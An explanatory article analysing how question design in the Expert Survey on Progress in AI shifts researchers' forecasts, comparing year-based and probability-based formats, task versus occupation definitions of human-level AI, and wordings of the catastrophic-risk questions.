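# How question design changes AI researchers' survey answers about timelines and catastrophic risk

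## What the surveys ask and what counts as question sensitivity

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire, run by the research group AI Impacts with various co-authors, in which people who publish AI research estimate when machines will reach certain abilities and how good or bad the results will be. In the 2023 round, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A separate group, picked at random from the same pool, estimated when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply, and their combined answers did not reach 50% until 2116. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the gap surprising in their October 2025 journal report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, because jobs seem to consist of tasks or something close to them.

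The gap is 69 years, and the nearer date was only 24 years away when people answered. A forecast that changes this much with the wording is hard to use without knowing which wording produced it. Question sensitivity means a change in the answers caused by the question rather than by who is answering or what they have learned in the meantime.

### Three points on a curve

The 2047 figure is for high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which the survey defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under the full wording in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents should ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror. They should also consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and assume that science continues without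 major disruption, so someone who expects a war to halt research for a decade should leave the war out of their forecast.

Few people would commit to a single year for HLMI's arrival, but they can estimate the probability that it will arrive by a given year. Timeline questions try to elicit these probabilities. Together they form a cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the year HLMI arrives. The CDF cannot fall as t increases, because if HLMI has arrived by 2040, it has also arrived by 2050.

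ESPAI collects three points on each respondent's probability curve, using one of two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability that the event has happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the probability that the event will have happened by each of three future dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

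*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the median answers from the raw 2023 data. For HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format, they were 5, 20 and 50 years. Suppose one respondent gave those three answers. Her probability of HLMI starts at or near zero in 2023 and reaches 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2073. It rises fastest between 2028 and 2043, gaining 40 percentage points in fifteen years, then takes another thirty years to gain the next 40. The remaining 10% is her probability that HLMI arrives after 2073 or never. Her answers don't specify the probabilities between those points, so the survey team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averages the curves.

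In 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 participants, roughly one in thirteen of those who answered timeline questions, because the probabilities decreased in later years, which is impossible for a valid curve. A few of these participants seem to have thought that the three probabilities should add to 100%.

### Who answers, and who gets which version

ESPAI recruits researchers by publication record. For the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied (21%). In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers published at the same two conferences and got 738 responses (17%). In 2023 the team contacted everyone with a findable email address who had published in any of six venues the year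 before. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a fourth round, from 2024.

With a 15% response rate, the figures may not represent the field. The team compared a sample of respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found, for instance, that industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents. But a low response rate affects comparisons between question versions much less, because of how ESPAI assigns the versions.

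The survey software randomly assigns each respondent a version of a question. A version, together with the people who get it, is an arm. Half of the 2023 respondents got the fixed-years format and half got fixed-probabilities, and each person kept the same format throughout. Before anyone reads a question, the two halves differ only by chance, so they contain about the same mix of optimists, professors, people who have read a lot about AI risk and people who have never thought about it. If the halves then give systematically different answers, the difference comes from the question. This holds even if the 2,778 respondents are unrepresentative of AI researchers, since both arms are then unrepresentative in the same way.

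Most other comparisons in these surveys lack random assignment. The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, but ChatGPT was released between the two rounds, and the invitation list grew from two venues to six. Researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the longer list probably doesn't explain the change. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away. Without random assignment, we cannot tell from the survey what causes this difference.

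Random assignment tests the combined effect of everything that differs between the arms. People who estimated when all jobs would be automatable had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, while people in the HLMI arm had not, so the 69-year difference between the arms can't be attributed to the word "job" alone. Dropping answers after assignment can also make the groups slightly less comparable, though the two HLMI formats ended with 875 and 837 usable responses, so this effect should be small. And since each person saw only one format, the data show that the groups' answers contradict each other, but not whether any individual would give contradictory answers if asked both versions.

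### Same question, nearly the same, or part of another

How much a gap between arms proves depends on the logic connecting the two questions.

Two questions are logically equivalent if, for anyone with coherent beliefs, the answer to one determines the answer to the other. The two timeline formats are equivalent in this sense because if F(2043) = 50%, then F reaches 50% in 2043 (barring flat stretches of the curve). Grace and colleagues pointed out in their report on the 2016 round that the formats are equivalent apart from sampling different points of the curve, and that respondents "do not treat them as logically equivalent". In 2023, respondents in the fixed-years arm put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, and those in the fixed-probabilities arm put it 17 years away. This gap is a framing effect in the strict sense, because two wordings of the same question drew different answers.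 No set of coherent beliefs in the population could have produced both curves, so at least one arm's answers misreport what people believe, if they believe anything definite. The gap alone does not show which arm's answers are wrong.

When two questions are only nearly equivalent, it is more debatable whether a gap between their answers is a framing effect. The standard example is asking about all tasks versus all jobs. Adamczewski considers it legitimate to treat these as two framings of one question. Grace and colleagues are more cautious in the 2025 report, calling the difference a framing effect only insofar as both phrases refer to the same event. Perhaps respondents took "occupation" to cover something that "task" does not. The gap is some mixture of framing effect and real difference in meaning, and the proportions cannot be determined from its size. To call the whole 69-year gap a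 framing effect, a reader has to argue from the meaning of the words, not from statistics, that no sensible difference between them could account for it.

Other questions differ in meaning, but their answers must still follow a certain order. The definition of HLMI is an example. An earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, required only a machine as good as a typical person at most professions. A machine that beats people at everything also meets that definition, so the easier milestone cannot come later than the harder one, and we should expect earlier dates for it. Similarly, a specific risk cannot be more probable than a broader risk that includes it.

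The 2023 ESPAI contains a test of this. Each respondent got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked about future AI advances causing it. The second asked about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it, which is one of several ways AI advances could do so. The third was like the first but added "within the next 100 years".

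| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

If every researcher gave a narrower outcome a probability no higher than that of the broader outcome that includes it, the median for the narrower outcome would be no higher either, and randomly assigned groups should show the same order apart from chance. The 100-year version fits this pattern, with a lower mean and an equal median. We can't conclude more from that, because people can coherently think that nearly all the risk falls within a century or that very little of it does. The loss-of-control version is higher than the broader question on every measure in the table.

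That looks like a clear violation, but part of it could be luck. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as the share answering 10% or more crosses one half. That share was 47% in one arm and 51% in the other. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so a four-point gap is only suggestive. But the 2022 round, with a much smaller sample, gave the same two medians in the same wrong order, which makes luck less likely.

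AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods argues that if the median is 5% within a hundred years, it is presumably at least 5% for all time. This inference is valid as long as answers to the broader question are at least as high as answers to the narrower one. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control version implies a median of at least 10% for the overall risk, while people asked directly about the overall risk gave a median of 5%. The claim that the median researcher gives 5% or more is consistent with the results from every version, but a claim of 10% is not.

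### Noise and disagreement

Sampling error, the chance variation just described, shrinks as samples grow, but disagreement among respondents does not. In the fixed-probabilities arm, the middle 70% of answers for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50. Wording cannot explain that spread, because everyone in the arm read the same question. A framing effect is a shift in answers between arms, and it can be large even when people within each arm agree closely, or small even when they disagree widely.

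Adamczewski warns that casual readers may confuse uncertainty about the average with disagreement among experts. The published ESPAI graphs have a narrow band around the average curve, which shows how precisely the survey estimates that average. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. When analysts pool the arms, the total spread includes the framing effect as well as the disagreement, and it is easy to describe all of it as disagreement. In a footnote, Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

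### Was there a number before the question?

That footnote touches on a disagreement about what the survey answers represent. On one view, respondents hold a reasonably stable belief about when HLMI will come, and each question format distorts how they report it. If so, there is a right answer to what AI researchers believed in October 2023, and survey designers could look for the format that distorts it least, or average over formats in the hope that some of the error cancels.

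The other view is that most people have no such number until someone asks, and then build one from whatever information they have, including the years, percentages and examples in the question. A respondent who reads "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" learns something about which dates the designers consider reasonable. If this view is right, respondents had no existing probability curve for either format to distort, and the average of two formats partly reflects which formats the designers chose.

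Some of ESPAI's side results bear on these views, though the survey was not designed to decide between them. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive, and the median respondent finished the questionnaire in about 16 minutes. It seems unlikely that most of them had a worked-out CDF before they started. They could still have had a rough belief, such as that HLMI will probably arrive in their lifetime but not soon. That belief would rule out some answers but would not tell them whether to answer 17 years or 34.

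## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format states three probabilities in words and numbers: a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that a milestone will be feasible. The fixed-years format usually asks about the next 10, 20 and 50 years, but for HLMI the last horizon is 40 years. That difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and Grace and colleagues retained it to keep the rounds comparable.

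### Why the answers should lie on one curve

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 20% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 40. In the fixed-years format, she enters those three probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities format, she has to enter something under 10 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and something over 40 years for 90%. In terms of her CDF F(t), with t now counted in years from the survey, the fixed-years format collects F(10), F(20) and F(40). The fixed-probabilities format collects Q(10%), Q(50%) and Q(90%), where Q(p) is the first time at which F reaches p. Q is F with the axes swapped, so all six points have to lie on the same curve.

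Nobody answered in both formats, so we can only check whether the answers are consistent by comparing groups. A coherent person gives "within 20 years" a probability of at least 50% exactly when her 50% date is at most 20 years away. So if people are randomly assigned to the two formats, the share of one group whose 50% date is within 20 years should equal, apart from chance, the share of the other group who give 20 years a probability of at least 50%.

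Median dates and median probabilities therefore trace the same curve, a property that Adamczewski uses when choosing how to combine answers. Other percentiles also match, but in reverse order, since the people with the earliest dates are the people with the highest probabilities. Means don't match, because a respondent who thinks HLMI will never arrive can make the average date infinite but only adds a zero to the average probability.

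### The gap for HLMI

The first measurement comes from the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues took the number of years until each respondent's 50% date for HLMI and regressed its logarithm on gender, citation count, seniority, region of undergraduate study and question format. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34 (p = 0.044), which corresponds to multiplying the number of years by e^−0.34, or about 0.71. Someone whose 50% date would be 40 years away in the fixed-years format would be expected to put it about 28 years away in the fixed-probabilities format. The standard error was 0.17, which gives a 95% interval for the multiplier of roughly 0.51 to 0.99, so the 2016 data alone are compatible with anything from halving the time to HLMI to almost no effect.

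In the same regression, the coefficient for having studied in North America rather than Asia is 1.05, which means that the North American group gave dates about 2.9 times as far away. In 2016, place of study was therefore associated with a much bigger difference than question format, although only the format was randomly assigned.

By 2023 this had reversed, and question format made a bigger difference than where respondents had studied. The 50% point was 34 years away in the fixed-years arm and 17 in the other, a gap of 17 years, while people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Each arm had more than 800 usable answers, so chance is very unlikely to explain the format gap. Grace and colleagues also found a gap in the same direction in 2022.

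The 17 and 34 come from fitted curves that the team then averaged, so it is worth checking them against what people typed. Adamczewski tabulates the raw 2023 answers:

| Respondents | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (fixed-probabilities) | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Early dates (15th percentile of years, 85th of probabilities) | 2, 7, 15 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
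| Median | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Late dates (85th percentile of years, 15th of probabilities) | 20, 50, 100 | 0%, 4%, 10% |

In the median row, the chance within 20 years is 50% in the first arm and 30% in the second. The first arm reaches 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years, while the second reaches them at 10 and 40 years. Both pairs of dates differ by a factor of two, about the same as in the fitted curves, so the fitting did not create the gap.

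The two arms' answers are closest in the near term. Drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians gives about a 23% chance of HLMI within 10 years, compared with 10% in the fixed-years arm. Respondents in both arms thus considered HLMI unlikely but quite possible within a decade. The difference grows to 20 percentage points at 20 years and about 27 at 40 years (77% compared with 50%). The fixed-years questions stop at 40 years, so we can't compare the arms beyond that.

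The outer rows show that the effect also appears among respondents with early or late dates. Those with early dates reach 50% after 7 years in one arm and after 10 in the other, and they are above 90% by year 40 in both. The gap between arms is much larger for respondents with late dates. In the fixed-years arm, they give HLMI a 10% chance within 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities arm, they reach 10% after 20 years and 50% after 50, which works out at about 37% by year 40. The two question formats therefore give quite different pictures of what the field's sceptics think.

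Changes in the forecasts over time are less sensitive to question format than the dates themselves. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 2022 round's figure of 37 years, which combined both formats. Grace and colleagues also compared only the fixed-probabilities answers from each round and found that the 50% date for HLMI had moved about 12 years closer.

The effect also appears for milestones other than HLMI, such as automating the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-probabilities arm, about 85% of respondents said the probability of this would reach 50% within 20 years. In the fixed-years arm, only about half gave it a probability of 50% or more within 20 years. These two shares would be equal if the groups' answers were consistent.

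AI Impacts' short page *Chance date bias* reports that the effect ran in the same direction among the AI experts in the 2016 round and among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who took part while the team was preparing the survey. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar to AI researchers. But both groups were answering questions about AI written by the same team. AI Impacts calls the evidence "modest" and says it had not seen the bias elsewhere.

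### A survey in which the median dates agree

The main contrary evidence comes from a survey about machine consciousness, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). In May 2024, the team asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when there would be an AI system with subjective experience, meaning one that perceives and feels things from its own point of view. They drew the researchers from the same six publication venues as the 2023 ESPAI.

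Some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist in 2024, 2034 and 2100, and the researchers' median answers were 1%, 25% and 70%. Others gave the years in which it would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, and the researchers' median answers were 2030, 2050 and 2100.

To compare the formats, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, read off the year at which it crossed 50%, and tested whether those years tended to be earlier in one group. They found no significant difference (p = .882). With 1,114 fitted curves across the two groups, the test would almost certainly have detected a doubling of the dates like the one in ESPAI.

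The agreement is only at the 50% point, though. Elsewhere the fitted curves differ a good deal. These are the median probabilities for researchers and public combined:

| Year | Fixed-years | Fixed-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 24% | 10% |
| 2034 | 30% | 14% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 70% | 94% |

The fixed-years curve is flatter. It starts higher than the other curve, crosses it in 2050 and ends well below it. A test of the 50% dates compares the curves only where they cross, so it misses the format effect on either side.

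The year when the fitted curve reaches 50% also depends on how the curve is fitted. Researchers in the fixed-probabilities arm gave their 50% year directly, and the median was 2050. Those in the fixed-years arm gave no probabilities for years between 2034 and 2100, so their 50% year usually had to be inferred from the shape of the fitted curve. A straight line between their median answers, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, reaches 50% in about 2071. If the probability instead rises in proportion to the logarithm of the years since 2024, fast at first and then more slowly, it reaches 50% in about 2055. The difference between the two formats is therefore about 20 years with the straight line and about 5 with the logarithmic curve.

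Dreksler and colleagues abandoned the two-parameter gamma curve that ESPAI uses, because it often cannot pass through three points. They kept only curves that matched each answer to within a year or a percentage point, but the answers still don't determine the curve's shape between those points. They also excluded 109 respondents whose answers none of their curves could match.

Respondents in the fixed-probabilities arm could not answer "never" because the text box accepted only a year. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made forecasts in that format earlier and less reliable.

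The survey separately asked everyone, in both arms, how likely it is that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist. The researchers' median answer was 10% and their mean was 29%. A quarter said 50% or more. Someone who gives "never" a 30% chance has no 90% date to report, because her probability that such a system will exist by any given date can't rise above 70%, and someone who gives it 60% has no 50% date either. Yet the survey asked people like this for both dates, and the analysis dropped any answer of 9999 or later, which is the kind of number someone might type to mean "never".

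The missing option cannot explain why the formats agreed. Forcing doubters to name a year and dropping the most extreme years both make the fixed-probabilities dates earlier. Those dates were already the earlier ones in ESPAI, so the missing option should have widened the difference between the formats. This makes the agreement at 50% more surprising and the fitting a more likely source of the ESPAI gap.

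The topic may also matter, because doubt about HLMI is mostly about timing, while doubt about machine consciousness is partly about whether it is possible at all and whether existing systems already have it. The average researcher in the fixed-years arm gave a 12% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed in 2024. Someone unsure whether AI can be conscious can reasonably give a probability that starts above zero and never gets close to 100%, which produces a flat curve. She can report that curve in the fixed-years format, but the fixed-probabilities format requires three dates, and unless she repeats one, they describe a curve that climbs from 10% to 90%.

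The format effect can differ in shape between surveys. For HLMI, the fixed-years format lowered the probability at every horizon. For subjective experience, it raised the probability in the near term and lowered it in the long term. In both surveys, people who answered with probabilities were less sure than people who answered with years that the event would have happened by the longest horizons. I would therefore not take the p-value of .882 as showing that the format effect is absent outside ESPAI.

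### What might cause the gap

No experiment has isolated the cause. The proposed explanations do make different predictions, however, and the existing answers can rule some of them out.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little. The fixed-years questions supply dates, and respondents may take those dates as a hint about when the event is likely. If so, the format should lead to earlier forecasts for distant events and perhaps later ones for near events.

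Full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, is a good test of whether the supplied dates anchor answers, because researchers expect it so late. In the fixed-probabilities arm, the median respondent put the 50% date 70 years away, well past the fixed-years arm's longest horizon of 50 years. Anchoring on 10, 20 and 50 years should have made the fixed-years answers earlier, but they were later, reaching a 10% chance after 50 years compared with 40 in the fixed-probabilities arm. The fixed-years answers were also later for the automation of retail sales, which researchers expect fairly soon, so the supplied dates can't be the main cause of the difference between the arms.

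Respondents were clearly adjusting their probabilities to the milestone, rather than ignoring the dates and writing down a comfortable rising series such as 10%, 30%, 50%. The median answers for FAOL were 0%, 2% and 10%, while those for the retail salesperson were 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50.

Anchoring on the supplied *probabilities* is harder to dismiss. A respondent who sees "small chance", "even chance" and "high chance" may feel that the date for the small chance should be soon, then space the other two out from there. Every ESPAI round has used 10%, 50% and 90%, so comparing rounds can't reveal this effect.

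Another possible explanation is that people who are unsure drift towards 50% when asked for a probability. This would flatten the fixed-years curve by raising low probabilities and lowering high ones. It fits the subjective-experience results very well, including the crossing at 50%. It also fits the retail salesperson answers at 50 years, where the fixed-years median of 90% is lower than the other arm implies. (A later section covers a related habit, spreading probability evenly over whatever categories a question offers.)

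A drift towards 50% doesn't explain the HLMI answers. The fixed-years medians were 10%, 30% and 50%. Drift can only have raised the first two, for 10 and 20 years, and they are already lower than the fixed-probabilities answers imply. If answers did drift, the gap at those dates would have been even larger without it.

The third explanation is that asking for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that there is such a year. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can easily enter low probabilities in the fixed-years format, but has to reject the question's premise in the fixed-probabilities format. ESPAI's text boxes allowed this, and Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" or "infinity" as 100,000,000 years.

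We can work out from the averages that hardly anyone answered "never". The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years, almost exactly what four "never" answers of 100,000,000 years would produce among the 875 people in that arm. The mean for the 50% date was about 1,310 years, which is too low for even one person to have answered "never".

In the fixed-years arm, by contrast, at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years. Some of them presumably expect it later in the century or in the next. But a quarter of the researchers in the consciousness survey gave "never" at least even odds on their topic, so it would be odd if fewer than one in 200 researchers doubted that the probability of HLMI would ever reach 90%. It seems more likely that many doubters in the fixed-probabilities arm named a year because the question asked for one. This would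 also explain why the late-date respondents differ so much between the formats.

The implied arrival doesn't explain the change at the 10% point. Someone who believes that HLMI may never come can still consistently give a 10% date, yet that date also doubled, from 5 years to 10. Perhaps people who have accepted a 90% date then choose earlier dates to fit before it, so that the implied arrival affects all three answers. Testing this guess would require a survey arm that asks for the 10% date alone. On present evidence, the implied arrival best explains the upper part of the curve and the sceptics' answers, but something else also affects the near-term answers.

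### Steadier answers and truer answers

If the two formats produce different answers, it would help to know which one people answer more accurately. Researchers can test this within weeks using forecasts of ordinary quantities, whereas HLMI forecasts take decades to check.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 conference poster by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, did this with 1,147 people recruited online. The participants forecast things like the closing value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on a particular day. In the quantile format, which works like fixed-probabilities, they gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the other format, they divided 100% among five ranges, such as 80 to 85 rubles. This resembles the fixed-years format in that the designers choose the values and the respondent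 supplies the probabilities, but it asks for the chance that the outcome falls in each range instead of a running total.

In the first forecasting survey, each person answered one set of six questions with quantiles and another set with ranges. In the last survey, they answered the same two sets with the formats swapped. Zhu and colleagues then checked whether the same people forecast well both times. The correlation between accuracy scores in the two surveys was .58 for quantile answers and .26 for ranges. Scores from the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy for quantile answers and 17% for ranges. Differences in accuracy between people were also more consistent across the six questions in a set when the answers were quantiles. On a standard measure of this consistency, where 1 is the maximum, the quantile sets scored between .54 and .76 and the range sets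 between .06 and .56.

These are measures of reliability, not accuracy. Suppose one forecaster is always 10 years too early and another is always 20 years too early. Their scores will rank them the same way every time, so reliability is perfect, but their average forecast is 15 years too early. Zhu and colleagues recommend the quantile format especially for finding talented forecasters, and a correlation of .58 is good evidence for that use. ESPAI has a different aim. It averages the answers of hundreds of people, which removes most of the random noise but leaves any error they share.

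The experiment also can't show indirectly which format is more accurate, because Zhu and colleagues scored each format with a different rule. Their simulations suggest that the rules account for some of the reliability gap. When the outcome was close to what people expected, the scores for range answers bunched together, which made good and bad forecasters hard to tell apart. When the outcome was a surprise, the only perfect scores went to poor forecasters who had assigned a high probability to an extreme range. In the quantile format, some participants gave values that went down as the probabilities went up, which suggests that they had misunderstood the task.

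In their report on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues cite Wallsten, Shlomi and colleagues (2016), *Efficiently Encoding and Modeling Subjective Probability Distributions for Quantitative Variables*, as evidence that asking for a year and asking for a probability produce different answers. The ESPAI team found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format produces more accurate predictions, so they average the two.

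These results don't transfer easily to AI timelines. The dollar has a closing value in rubles on every trading day, so a participant can name a 95% value without accepting anything she doubts. Naming a year by which HLMI is 95% likely to arrive implies that it is at least 95% likely to arrive eventually, which a researcher may doubt. Giving a probability for a fixed year doesn't imply this, and the experiments on ordinary quantities don't test the effect of that difference.

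## All tasks or all occupations

Asking about all occupations instead of every task roughly quadruples the forecast time, a larger effect than asking for probabilities instead of years, which roughly doubles the forecast time to HLMI. In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 93 years.

The survey team meant both questions to measure the same thing. In their report on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues list them and a third set of questions, about recent progress, as different framings of one prediction. The 2022 questionnaire labels the occupation questions "HLMI via jobs" (AI Impacts, 2022).

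### The two definitions side by side

An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. The survey's restatement is that, whichever occupation we pick, "machines could be built to carry out the task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can.

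| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| Help from people | None | None |
| Aspects where being human is an advantage in itself | Ignore | Ignore |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Feasibility |
| Major disruption to science | Assume there is none | No instruction |
| Earlier questions in the same block | None about occupations | Four named jobs, then the last job to become automatable |

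The restatement calls an occupation a "task", which suggests that its writers saw no important difference between the two. It also sets a slightly lower bar, because it requires only that machines *could be built*, whereas respondents in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* estimate the probability that HLMI "exists". Read literally, this wording should lead respondents to predict FAOL a little earlier than HLMI, if it has any effect.

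### Why FAOL should not come later

HLMI arrives in the first year that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Surgery becomes automatable when machines meet that standard on all of a surgeon's tasks, and FAOL arrives when they meet it on the tasks of every occupation. HLMI requires all of those tasks too, so FAOL can't arrive after HLMI. It could arrive earlier if the last task to be automated were one that nobody does for a living.

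This argument assumes that occupations consist of tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) makes the same assumption and gives the example of AI that does half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Jobs may seem harder to automate than tasks because people have often seen a job survive after software took over some of its tasks, but have never seen software take over all of them.

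Workers decide what to do next, notice when a plan has failed and keep projects going for a year, so "every task" includes these things unless a task has to be short and self-contained, like the laundry folding and speech transcription that ESPAI covers elsewhere. Some respondents may well have read "task" that way, which would make a job more than a list of tasks. Trust and accountability do little to distinguish jobs from tasks, because both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself.

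The argument also assumes that if machines can do each task more cheaply than people, they can do the whole job more cheaply. Combining the machines has a cost, and could take some time after they can do the last task. That could justify a lag of a few years, but hardly one of seventy, because by then machines would also be better than people at combining them.

### The gap in three surveys

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
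|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates come from Grace and colleagues' 2025 report, although its appendix gives the 2016 FAOL date as 2138. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023, so the size of the gap in the first two rounds is uncertain. In every round, though, the gap is in the direction that the argument above rules out.

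The raw answers show that curve fitting did not create the gap. Adamczewski gives these medians for 2023:

| | FAOL | HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 40, 70, 100 | 5, 20, 50 |
| Chance within 10 and 20 years | 0%, 2% | 10%, 30% |
| Chance at the longest horizon | 10% (50 years) | 50% (40 years) |

The gap is proportionally largest at the early end. The 10% date is eight times as far away for FAOL as for HLMI, and the 90% date is twice as far away.

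A typical answer about HLMI would have been extreme in the FAOL group, where only about 15% of people put the date for a 50% chance of FAOL within 20 years. The results were similar when the question asked for probabilities by fixed dates. The median probabilities for HLMI were 10% within 10 years and 30% within 20 years, which match the 85th percentile of answers for FAOL.

Adamczewski also found that opinion about FAOL is polarised. When he read the probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 off each person's fitted curve, the values clustered near 0% and near 100%. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. Some respondents may have taken FAOL to mean much the same as HLMI while others took it to mean something far more demanding. The split could also appear if everyone read the question the same way. If people disagree about the date and each is fairly confident, most of their curves will be near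 0% or near 100% in any given year. The FAOL medians do suggest confidence, since the 90% date is only two and a half times as far away as the 10% date, compared with ten times for HLMI.

### A third route to the same date

The team's third set of questions avoids both definitions. Respondents said which area of AI they had worked in longest and for how long, then estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Dividing the years by the fraction projects how long the whole distance will take. For example, an estimate of a quarter of the distance in 5 years gives a projection of 20 years.

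The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. If anything, 19 years is too long, because the method assumes a constant pace of progress. But 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said the first half. The formula in the appendix also measures time from when the respondent started in the area, so if the 19 years come straight from it, some of those years have already passed.

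The median of 19 years is compatible with either the HLMI or the FAOL date, although it looks like support for the HLMI date. It is the projected time by which half of the respondents' areas would reach human level, which is easier than HLMI because HLMI also requires the hardest task in any area. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of areas corresponds to human-level performance on everything, and that some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods rather than abilities. They still think it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own field to reach human level much earlier than AI in general. That seems less surprising if a few abilities lag far behind the rest, as many people in the FAOL group appear to expect.

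### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They suggest several possibilities in their report and its earlier preprint, and the survey's other results are relevant to most of them.

The FAOL question doesn't tell respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so people who expect a war or a ban on AI research would give later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. Suppose the two events are the same and only this instruction separates the answers. The mean probability within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. The FAOL figure has to be at least 18.3% multiplied by the chance of no disruption, so that chance can be at most about one in three. The average respondent would then have to see at least about a two in three chance of a major disruption to science within 10 years. That is hard to believe, especially as people in the same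 group gave retail sales an even chance of being automatable within 20 years, also without the instruction. The missing instruction may account for a little of the gap.

The questions that come before FAOL are a better candidate explanation. After dating the four named jobs, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just put that occupation 80 years away can't coherently put all occupations 30 years away. Respondents in the HLMI group never had to think of the occupation that would be hardest to automate. If this is the explanation, the earlier questions may have corrected an oversight instead of introducing a bias, and the FAOL date would be the more considered one.

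However, respondents were already giving late dates before they had to think about the last job to be automated. In 2016, the median date for automating AI research was 109 years away among respondents who had studied in Asia and 124 years away among those who had studied in North America. Their median dates for HLMI, which includes every task an AI researcher does, were 30 and 74 years away. In 2023, the date for AI researchers was again later than the date for HLMI, and this time the date for surgeons was too.

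The most direct comparison of a job with its tasks comes from AI research. One of ESPAI's narrow milestones is to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference could accept. In Grace and colleagues' preprint, the 50% forecast for this milestone is 19 years, earlier than for HLMI, while the forecast for the job of AI researcher is later than for HLMI. The milestone has no cost requirement and covers only one paper, so it isn't equivalent to the job. Still, writing such papers is a large part of the job, and the difference suggests that respondents picture much more than this when asked about the whole occupation.

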